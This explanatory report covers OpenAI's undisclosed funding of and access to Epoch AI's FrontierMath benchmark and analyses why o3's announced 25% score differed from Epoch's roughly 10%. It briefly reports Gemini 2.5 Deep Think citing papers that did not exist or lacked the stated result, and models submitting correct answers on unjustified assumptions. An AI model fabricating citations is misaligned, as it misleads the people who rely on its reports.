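# OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark and the dispute over o3's score

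## What is FrontierMath, and what did OpenAI announce in December 2024?

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, built to test AI models. Epoch presented it on 8 November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25%. Two disputes followed. The first began when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. The second began in April 2025, when Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3 and measured about 10%.

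### Epoch AI and its reasons for a new test

Epoch AI studies how fast AI is advancing and what drives the advance. When it built FrontierMath, its funding came mainly from grants by one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists four such grants between June 2022 and April 2024, totaling about $13.2 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the next largest gift from those years as $100,000. Epoch AI also does paid work, some of it for companies whose models it tests. Its clients include Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, for the development of FrontierMath.

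A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. It stops being useful once every good model gets nearly everything right, and by late 2024 the standard mathematics benchmarks had reached that point. *FrontierMath*, Epoch's launch announcement (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reports that the top models scored above 90% on both GSM-8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

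The problems in the older tests were also on the internet, and developers train models on text from the internet. This can lead to contamination, where a model sees test problems or their answers during training and its score overstates its ability. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the usual case as a model reproducing a solution instead of deriving one. It adds that the two are hard to distinguish in mathematics, because combining known results in a new way can be legitimate research. To avoid contamination, Epoch commissioned unpublished problems and kept nearly all of them off the internet.

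### What a problem looks like

More than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. According to Scientific American, Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a mathematics doctorate, for the project in September 2024; he became its lead mathematician. Other experts reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Reviewers checked a random sample a second time and found that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. That estimate was much too low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems after an audit in 2026.

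Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number but sometimes a matrix or a formula, that a short program can check. This means Epoch doesn't have to grade proofs, which is slow and partly subjective. Because answers like these can be easier to guess, Epoch asked for "guessproof" problems, whose answers are large numbers or complicated objects. The chance of guessing one correctly without doing the mathematics should be below 1%.

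One of the public sample problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* is to find a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the curve of all pairs (x, y) with p(x) = p(y) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. That curve always contains the line x = y, and for most polynomials the rest of it is a single piece. To narrow the choice to one polynomial, p must also be odd, with real coefficients, leading term x¹⁹ and linear term −19x. The solver must then calculate p(19).

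The published solution turns this into a question about symmetry. For a typical number z, the equation p(x) = z has 19 solutions. As z travels around a loop in the complex plane, these solutions can trade places, and the group of all such rearrangements determines how many pieces the curve has. Because 19 is prime, a theorem of William Burnside applies. Either the curve has only two pieces, or the group is small, with a size that divides 19 × 18. A count of the places where solutions merge then leaves two possibilities. One is essentially x¹⁹ itself, whose curve consists of 19 straight lines and so breaks the rule against lines only. The other is the Chebyshev polynomial T₁₉, the classical polynomial that expresses cos 19θ in terms of cos θ. Its curve has ten pieces. Rescaling it to fit the remaining conditions gives p(x) = 2T₁₉(x/2), and therefore

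p(19) = 1876572071974094803391179.

Nobody arrives at that 25-digit number by luck, but a solver who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials factor in unusual ways could try T₁₉, confirm by computer that it meets the conditions, and submit the right number without proving that no other polynomial would do. The grading program checks only the number. How much this matters varies by problem. One contributor, in a comment on the 2025 essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that he had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, while another admitted not having fully taken in the requirement. The same weakness later turned up among the hardest problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that in the first three of these that AI models solved, the models made correct assumptions without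 properly justifying them.

A score also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model in a test, which sets the prompt, tools, token limit and method of submitting answers. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current setup. The model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. The limit is one million tokens per problem. Epoch raised it tenfold in November 2025 because models were reaching the old limit more and more often, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

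### Difficulty and the first scores

The base set of 300 problems has three levels of difficulty. Tier 1, about 25% of the set, contains problems at a hard undergraduate or Olympiad level, though some require more advanced tools. Tier 2, about 50%, is graduate-level work. Tier 3, the remaining 25% or so, resembles the exploratory problems a doctoral student meets early in research. Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems, in 2025, so the o3 announcement did not cover it.

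When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, Epoch tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had ample time to work on the problems and could write and run code. None solved more than 2% of them.

Much of the benchmark's reputation came from comments by Fields medallists, which Epoch quoted beside that result. Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging" and thought that in the near term, solving them would take either a real expert in the area or something like a graduate student working with an AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers wrote that they looked like things he "had no idea how to solve" and placed them on a different level from International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both men were describing a selection of the research-level problems, as Besiroglu and colleagues stated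 when introducing the quotations. But the announcement did not mention tiers, so a reader could easily have thought the remarks applied to the whole set, a quarter of which was at about Olympiad level.

### The announcement of 20 December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 on the last day of a twelve-day series of livestreams. In the broadcast, transcribed in OpenAI's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, the company's head of research, Mark Chen, presented the model's results in programming, science and competition mathematics, and said that models were close to the maximum score on many existing tests. He then described FrontierMath as "today the toughest mathematical benchmark out there". He said that every model then available scored below 2%, while o3 "in aggressive test time settings" scored over 25%. OpenAI's chart showed the exact figure, 25.2%, at the top of a two-part bar.

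Chen's phrase refers to test-time compute, the computing a model uses to work out an answer rather than the computing used to train it. With more test-time compute, a model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose among them. In the same broadcast, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, with low compute and 87.5% with high compute. Chen did not say how much computing o3 had used on FrontierMath, how many attempts it had made at each problem or what tools it had.

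Outsiders could not test o3 for themselves when OpenAI announced its results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the broadcast by saying that the company was not launching the model that day. Willison (2024) noted in *Live blog* that only researchers who applied to help with safety testing would get access, first to the smaller o3-mini and later to o3. OpenAI hoped to release o3 shortly after the end of January, but the public did not get it until April. Epoch did not take part in the FrontierMath run, and nobody from Epoch appeared on the broadcast, so OpenAI was the only source for that score. By contrast, Greg Kamradt, the president of the foundation behind ARC-AGI, presented the day's other headline result, o3's score on ARC-AGI, and said that his organisation had verified it.

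The number startled many people who followed mathematics and AI. In the essay on over-updating, a former IMO silver medalist writes that he asked Glazer about it the next day. Glazer was also shocked, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO". When o3-mini became available, the essayist found that it could not solve a single recent IMO problem, although OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool.

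Part of his explanation is that problems with numerical answers often require wide knowledge and careful calculation more than invention. Another of Epoch's public samples, which fits that description, is to count the quadruples of 1000 × 1000 matrices that satisfy certain equations. A solver who recognises the equations as the standard description of the symmetries of five objects then has only a routine problem to solve, about the ways of writing 1000 as a sum of 1s, 4s, 5s and 6s. A student would need to know a good deal of algebra to recognise them, but a model trained on the textbooks may do so immediately.

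OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of the Tier 3 problems, not far below its overall rate, which suggests that o3 had not simply solved the easiest quarter of the set. The tiers seem to have tracked what is hard for people better than what is hard for models, which made it difficult to say what a score of 25% meant.

A viewer would reasonably have assumed that Epoch held the problems, that OpenAI had never seen them, and that o3's 25% was therefore a score on problems new to the model. Chen called FrontierMath Epoch's benchmark and its problems novel and unpublished. A thread about the results, which *o3 oh my* reproduced at the time, went further, describing the problems as "held-out" and FrontierMath as one of two test sets "strongly guaranteed to be uncontaminated". Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, likewise told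 *Fortune* readers that the problems were new so that a model could not have seen them in training.

Held-out problems are usually ones that developers keep out of a model's training so that they can test it on new material. In the dispute over FrontierMath, the term has a narrower meaning. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) describes the held-out set as 50 problems from the first three tiers whose statements OpenAI has but whose solutions Epoch withholds from it.

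Access to a test can also raise scores when no model trains on it. A developer who can run the benchmark at will may try several designs, keep the one that scores best and repeat. Some of the improvement from this process, called hill-climbing, may be specific to that test. A viewer who believed that only Epoch could run FrontierMath would have had no reason to consider this possibility.

AI models have since scored far above 25%. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, where the best result in July 2025 had been about 5%. Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

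## What did OpenAI's money buy, and who was told?

Epoch described the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI in a post on its website around 23 January 2025, about five weeks after the o3 broadcast.

### The contract

OpenAI paid for and owns 300 advanced problems, which Epoch AI described as the core of the benchmark. OpenAI has all the problem statements, and all the solutions except those to the held-out set, which Epoch was still finishing that January. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else, and needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor.

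Under these terms, competitors such as Google and Anthropic could learn how their models scored when Epoch tested them, but only OpenAI had the problems and could run the full test itself. Owning the problems did not give OpenAI control over what Epoch published, as Epoch showed in April 2025 when it reported a low score for o3.

OpenAI supplied technical expertise as well as money. Epoch says it had approached several other potential funders first. Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, had paid for an earlier pilot. Someone who advised Epoch at that stage later wrote that the project had been focusing on Olympiad-level problems, and that they had mainly recommended moving to research-level problems.

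The price OpenAI paid is not public. Epoch AI's funding page gives dollar amounts for most grants and donations but not for contract work. One reader of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate a cost of $400,000 to $2 million. The advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem and $200,000 a year for a project lead, who would work for about seven months. The estimate may well be too high, because it assumed roughly 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned.

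### From the first paper to the apology

Before presenting FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name the company, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper do not mention OpenAI's support. Version 5 appeared on 20 December, about seven hours before the o3 livestream. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that this version included the footnote "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

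Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, also thanked OpenAI on X that day. Readers could now learn that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but Epoch did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

In mid-January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the dataset pointed out the footnote on LessWrong, posting as "meemi". The contractor wrote that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and that Epoch had not told them even on 20 December. The contractor also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

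Besiroglu replied on 19 January, confirming that OpenAI had a large fraction of both and saying it had agreed verbally not to train models on them. He called Epoch's lack of openness a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors and made that right a condition of the deal. He also admitted that Epoch had been inconsistent, telling only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming it. He apologised for the secrecy, but not for taking OpenAI's money or giving it the problems.

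A second apology appeared in a thread on X at about the time of Epoch's post. Effective Altruism Forum member bruce, who kept a running summary of the exchanges, added the thread to it on 24 January. In its post, Epoch said it had "not communicated clearly enough" about its relationship with OpenAI. The contractor thought this understated the problem, because Epoch had advertised FrontierMath as secure and free of contamination concerns while under an agreement not to reveal the relationship.

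### Did the contract require Epoch's silence?

Besiroglu's first reply and Epoch's post give different impressions of how much Epoch could have told the contributors. On 19 January, Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. About four days later, Epoch wrote that the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

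The statements are compatible if the contract protected OpenAI's identity but allowed Epoch to say that it had a sponsor. Besiroglu's first reply supports this reading because it said Epoch had told some mathematicians about lab funding, which a complete ban would have forbidden. If so, Epoch could not name OpenAI, but it could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying. The first reply emphasized the contract so heavily that it made Epoch look more constrained than it was.

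On this reading, it is still unclear what Epoch could have said about access. Besiroglu listed OpenAI's access to the data among the things the contract kept secret. Epoch's later post doesn't say whether Epoch could have told contributors that the unnamed sponsor would receive their problems and solutions, which probably mattered more to some of them than the sponsor's name. Outsiders can't check, because the post summarises the agreement without quoting it.

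The contract also does not seem to explain Epoch's conduct over the following month. By 20 December Epoch had permission to name OpenAI and had done so in the paper, but according to the contractor it still did not tell the mathematicians. Some LessWrong commenters suspected that Epoch had kept quiet because contributors might leave. The contractor suggested, more innocently, that the people recruiting mathematicians might not have taken part in the meetings with OpenAI, or might not have thought about what the agreement meant for their recruits. Epoch's statement that its communication "should have been more systematic and transparent" is consistent with either explanation.

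### What the contributors believed

Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them on Overleaf and Colab, online services for writing mathematical documents and running code. The stated purpose was to keep the questions from leaking. According to the contractor, most people took this to mean that the questions and answers would stay entirely private and that only Epoch would run the benchmark. On this view, the main remaining risk was that an AI company might recover the questions from its own logs when Epoch tested a model. News coverage in November 2024 encouraged the same belief by reporting that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

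The precautions still protected the problems from the public internet and from other developers. But contributors who followed these strict rules to keep their work from AI companies in general were writing problems for a benchmark that one such company, OpenAI, was funding.

TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath told Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, that they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. The six were among more than 60 contributors, so their answers can't show how common this view was, but they suggest that knowing about the access could have affected some people's decisions to take part.

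At least one contributing mathematician had guessed that OpenAI was involved. They wrote on LessWrong that it had been clear from the beginning, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. They thought the project did less for AI safety, relative to how much it might advance AI, than their other research did, and drafted an email withdrawing from it. They never sent it, and later decided that staying had been right because they had learned from working on something with a direct impact, though they remained unsure whether that impact was good or bad.

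That account shows that a contributor could suspect the truth and still choose to take part. It is weak evidence that the others had enough information to choose, because the writer spoke only for themselves and was guessing.

### The argument over disclosure

Much of the criticism was about consent. Some people who worked on FrontierMath worried about the dangers of advanced AI. They might gladly help build a test to warn the public about new abilities, but not one that a developer could use at will to improve its models. One defender of Epoch asked how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself with only a short delay. A critic agreed that the delay might have been short if the mathematicians were equally willing to work for OpenAI directly, but Epoch's silence made it impossible to know whether they were.

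On its funding page, Epoch AI describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and acknowledges that many of its projects, including the FrontierMath partnership, may advance the field. Contributors therefore can't assume that Epoch shares their view of the risks, which makes it more important for them to know who will receive their work.

The contractor also complained about pay, arguing that many people will accept less money from a nonprofit than they would ask for a project commissioned by OpenAI, so contributors may have unknowingly given a large company a discount. The contractor considered this a relatively minor complaint and gave no figures for what mathematicians would have charged OpenAI.

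Other critics were more concerned about the people reading the scores. Meyer quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that human-level AI is close, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch, the competitive advantage they had given it, and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly, including through data augmentation (making new training examples from existing ones). Epoch disclosed much of what he wanted to know about the business arrangements in its post, published about two days after Meyer's article.

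Glazer wrote on Reddit that he personally believed OpenAI's score, and that the company had no incentive to lie about its internal results. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the Nobel laureate economist Paul Romer saw this as the reasoning of someone trained in science. Scientists who lie about a result usually get caught eventually and lose their careers, so lying isn't in their interest. Romer argued that companies competing to dominate a market have different incentives. A company's lie may only need to last until it has an unbeatable lead. Customers who later learn the truth may want to punish the company, but by then they have no other supplier.

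Romer's argument explains how a company could profit from deception, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lied about o3. His account of the market also fits later events poorly, since OpenAI did not gain an unbeatable lead. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported that Google's model set a new record of 29% on Tiers 1–3 in 2025. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch did test the released model three months later, although that would not have fully satisfied him, because he objected to any test whose problem statements OpenAI already had. His warning about relying on a sponsor's reputation doesn't depend on these predictions. Glazer vouched for OpenAI's honesty as a personal opinion, and he said that Epoch could not confirm the score until it had done its own evaluation.

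In its January post, Epoch AI defended itself by saying that work of this quality and scale "requires substantial resources" and that OpenAI's ownership was typical of commissioned work. The Decoder agreed that such benchmarks are expensive to create, and thought that the secrecy did not in itself reduce FrontierMath's quality or significance. But it argued that the funding of such an important test should have been completely open from the start.

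These points justify charging a sponsor, and perhaps giving it the problems, but not hiding the arrangement. Several people on LessWrong made this distinction, including one who wrote that the concealment bothered them but the money and OpenAI's access to the solutions did not. Another saw no problem with safety organisations taking money from AI labs as long as they didn't claim otherwise, and a leading critic of the FrontierMath deal agreed.

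Disclosing the funding would not have answered every objection, though. One commenter came to think that the undisclosed funding was relatively minor, and that the serious issue was letting people believe no developer could use the benchmark for hill-climbing when OpenAI could. If the first version of the paper had said "funded by OpenAI", readers would have known about a possible conflict of interest, but not who could see the problems. Epoch's later promises covered both funding and access.

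### Epoch's practice since

In its January 2025 post, Epoch promised to give contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information without being asked. Around the same time, LessWrong users asked whether OpenAI or another AI company would receive a new benchmark Epoch was developing to test how well models operate computers. An Epoch employee replied that their best guess was that the benchmark would stay private and under Epoch's control, as far as feasible, but declined to make a public commitment for the organisation.

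OpenAI also funded Tier 4, but has less access to it than to the first three tiers. OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 30 of the original 50 problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20.

Epoch AI now displays a notice next to the benchmark's scores saying that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The notice refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. Some posts about new results give more detail. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) states that OpenAI had all 290 of the non-public problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In December 2024, readers would have had to find a footnote in the fifth version of a paper, and that footnote gave none of these numbers.

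Epoch also discloses when a developer pays it to examine a model. A note near the top of its report on Deep Think says that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch kept editorial control. A similar note in its *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* says that xAI, which made Grok 4, paid for the evaluation.

Both reports contain findings that the sponsors may not have liked. The Grok report calls some charts in xAI's announcement misleading and concludes that the model "did not shine" on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Deep Think report describes several cases in which the model cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the stated result. These criticisms are some evidence that Epoch had real editorial control. They don't rule out subtler effects of payment, such as a choice of tests that suits the customer. Both notes also advertise Epoch's evaluations as a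 service to model developers.

OpenAI has remained a partner of Epoch AI, whose published list of collaborations includes a FrontierMath data audit with OpenAI in 2026, the year Epoch corrected the benchmark. Philanthropic money has also gone into improving FrontierMath, including a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025. Epoch discloses on the same page that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

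Epoch departed further from the original terms with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the pilot of 14 problems. OpenAI did not commission these problems, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the benchmark.

Nobody has solved the problems, so Epoch AI has no solutions to give a sponsor. It publishes the exact prompts, so anyone can try them on a model. It sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed answer works. When Epoch announced the pilot, it promised to grant this access uniformly and to give no buyer exclusive access. A buyer whose model finds an answer that a verifier accepts must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and the three share publication rights.

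A developer can still use a verifier to check its models' attempts privately, but its competitors can buy the same access. When the full benchmark launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

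## Why did OpenAI report 25% and Epoch about 10%?

OpenAI released o3 to the public in mid-April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch reported that the model scored about 10% on FrontierMath in its own test, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. The two tests used different versions of o3, amounts of computing, scaffolds and sets of problems. Most of the gap probably comes from the large amount of computing used in December and from changes to the model before its release. OpenAI disclosed too little about its December run for outsiders to work out how much each contributed.

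### The two tests

Epoch tested the released o3 on the 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1–3, while OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. At the time, Epoch allowed 100,000 tokens per problem, a tenth of its current limit. Epoch did not know for certain why the scores differed, but suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more test-time compute, or that the different set of problems might explain the gap.

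In Epoch's results, o3 also scored below two smaller OpenAI models. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o4-mini did best, with 15% to 19%, followed by o3-mini and then o3.

OpenAI had already published a figure for o3 similar to Epoch's. Its December chart showed o3's result as a two-part bar, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reported that the lower score matched Epoch's. Glazer also described two scores in the o3 announcement, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Chen mentioned only the higher score in the broadcast.

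OpenAI showed its lower and higher scores for o3 in a single bar, which suggests that both come from the same model on the same problems. If so, the way OpenAI ran o3 was enough to raise its score from about 10% to 25%, and Epoch's result is close to what OpenAI itself got with less demanding settings.

### The same gap with o3-mini

Epoch had seen a similar discrepancy a few months earlier with o3-mini, which it measured at 11%. OpenAI reported that the model, at its high reasoning setting, solved 9% of FrontierMath in one attempt without tools, and 20% when success on any of eight attempts counted. With a Python tool, it solved 32% on the first attempt.

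Access to Python doesn't by itself explain OpenAI's 32%. Epoch's scaffold also allowed Python, yet Epoch got a score close to OpenAI's score without tools. Counting the best of several attempts doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI reported the 32% as a first-attempt score.

Glazer had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring run, the text the model wrote while working on the problems. He described them as extremely long internal dialogues in which the model caught many of its own mistakes and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. He didn't know exactly what produced the high scores, but suggested some combination of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting, where a model makes many attempts and submits its most common answer. He was "pretty sure" that the public couldn't get the same performance from the model.

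The two organisations also found different patterns across the tiers. Epoch found that o3-mini, at its medium setting, did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. In OpenAI's high-scoring run, the Tier 3 score was only a few points below the overall score. Longer reasoning may have helped most on the harder problems, but this comparison can't establish that because the runs also differed in reasoning setting and problem set.

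Gaps this large are unusual. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores with its own on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found that most agreed closely and that systematic overestimation was rare. But GPQA questions are multiple-choice, and long calculations and running code help a model less on them than on FrontierMath.

### A different model

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in an April 2025 livestream that the released o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed than the version OpenAI had demonstrated in December. He said this might produce "disparities" in benchmark results, but thought the released model was much better for users, partly because it answered faster.

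The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, had tested both versions of o3. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December version and that users could not get as much test-time compute as the December version had. OpenAI had also added image processing and tuned the model for chat and other products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

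The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, compared with 76% and 88% for the December version. At the high setting, the released model answered only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for ARC Prize to score it reliably.

These results confirm that the December scores did not describe the released model, but they are a poor guide to how far o3's mathematics score should have fallen. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released model directly on that dataset. Some of the drop in the puzzle scores may therefore be due to this difference in training.

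OpenAI's own later test gives a better estimate for mathematics. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 15.8% on FrontierMath at high reasoning effort and with Python. That is about nine percentage points below OpenAI's December figure and six above Epoch's.

| Model | Who ran the test | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI | Aggressive test-time compute | 25.2% |
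| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI | Lower figure in the chart | 10% or less |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Python | 32% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No tools | 9% |
| o3-mini (high) | Epoch | Epoch's scaffold, with Python | 11% |
| o3, released version | Epoch | Epoch's scaffold, with Python | about 10% |
| o3, released version (high) | OpenAI | Python | 15.8% |

The nine-point fall probably comes mainly from changes in the model and the computing power, since OpenAI ran both tests. However, it did not state how many problems it used for the later score or how long o3 could work on each.

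The remaining six points are harder to explain. OpenAI's later results were not generally higher than Epoch's. It reported 15.4% for o4-mini, at the bottom of Epoch's range for that model, and 26.3% for GPT-5, which Epoch eventually measured at 27%. Epoch's setup may have suited o3 badly, or o3 may have scored low by chance.

### More computing and a better scaffold

A token limit can lower a model's score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% under the usual limit of 100,000 tokens, which it exceeded on 3% of the problems. With a limit of one million tokens, it scored 29% and never ran out of tokens.

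The limit probably lowered the released o3's score by less than this, because models seem to have reached it less often in April 2025 than in November, when Epoch raised it. Even for GPT-5, the effect was small compared with a 15-point gap. Epoch also could not have recreated OpenAI's December settings just by raising the limit, because a higher limit lets a model reason for longer only if it would otherwise have run out of tokens.

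Allowing more attempts can raise the score much more. In a series of 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with one attempt, 35% with two, 43% with eight and 46% with all 32. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which requires knowing the correct answer. A real system must choose among its attempts without knowing the answer, for example by majority vote, so it would usually gain less. If OpenAI combined many attempts in December, this could explain several points of o3's score, but the company did not disclose whether it did.

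Scaffolds can produce even larger differences. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a 2026 test in which ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI with two scaffolds. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which gives every model the same minimal interface. It scored 99.9%, at a lower total cost, with OpenAI's scaffold, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. We can't infer how much OpenAI's scaffold added to o3's score from a different test of a much later model, but the result shows that a 15-point difference between two scaffolds is possible.

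OpenAI's reporting of FrontierMath scores became an issue again when it launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the company had changed the Tier 4 scores of two other models within hours of first publishing them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83% by the next day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back, while Astra's score did not change. OpenAI said that results vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. Tier 4 had only 41 private problems by then, so Fable's ten-point drop amounted to four problems.

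### Chance and the change of problems

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between 25% and 10%. If we treat the problems as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score p on n problems, a measure of how far it typically strays by luck, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the two tests this gives:

OpenAI, 25% of 180: √(0.25 × 0.75/180) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

Epoch, 10% of 290: √(0.10 × 0.90/290) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

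The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. This assumes the two samples were independent. They probably shared many problems, which would usually make the standard error smaller and the gap even harder to explain by chance.

No whole number of problems out of 180 gives 25.2%, since 45 is 25.0% and 46 is 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different number of problems, but neither would change the conclusion much.

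The change of problem set can't easily explain the gap either. Epoch's 10% corresponds to about 29 solved problems out of 290. Even if all 180 of OpenAI's problems were among those 290 and included every problem o3 solved in Epoch's test, o3 would have scored only 29/180, or about 16%, on OpenAI's set. A score of 25% would have required solving 45 problems.

Even 16% requires o3 to have solved none of the other 110 problems. If those were as hard for o3 as the first 180, the chance that all 29 problems it solved were in the older set would be less than one in a million. The added problems could have been harder, but this result would require them to be almost impossible for o3.

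A different mix of tiers wouldn't be enough to explain the gap either. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes Glazer's estimate that, of the problems models had solved so far, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Tier 1 makes up about a quarter of the benchmark, so models solved its problems at roughly 1.6 times the overall rate. If the same proportions held for o3, it would have scored only about 16% on a test of only Tier 1 problems, up from 10%.

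Both calculations limit how much of the gap the problem set alone could explain, but it could still have made a smaller contribution alongside the model and the computing. OpenAI's access to the problems may also have influenced the December score, but it isn't needed to explain why the same chart contained both a high and a low figure.

Errors in the benchmark make it harder to compare old scores with new ones. In the June 2026 revision, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reported that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Some correct answers had presumably counted as wrong in the earlier tests, which could have lowered both OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. The errors would help explain the gap only if they were more common in the problems OpenAI hadn't used.

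Retesting the released o3 could show how much the token limit and the errors in the problems affected its score, but it would not settle what the December version could do. Epoch reran a selection of recent, high-performing models after raising the limit, and later added scores on the corrected problems for some notable models. It did not name o3 in its notice of either change.

### When public models reached 25%

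Publicly available models reached about 25% in Epoch's own tests roughly nine months after OpenAI's announcement. By September 2025, Epoch had recorded 24.8% for GPT-5. It later found that a bug had caused it to test GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort instead of high, and the corrected score was 27%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached 29% soon afterwards. Epoch tested it by hand through Google's app, where the model could search the web, so its score isn't strictly comparable with GPT-5's.

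These results show that models released less than a year after the o3 broadcast could reach 25%. They make OpenAI's December score more plausible but can't confirm it, because Epoch tested newer models under different conditions.

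## Did OpenAI's access to the problems raise its models' scores?

The published results give no clear sign that OpenAI's models did better on the problems OpenAI had than on those Epoch withheld. But the comparisons are small, and on Tiers 1–3 they don't rule out an advantage of up to about 25 percentage points. They are also poor at detecting hill-climbing, which several critics thought more likely than training on the answers.

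### What OpenAI could have done with the problems

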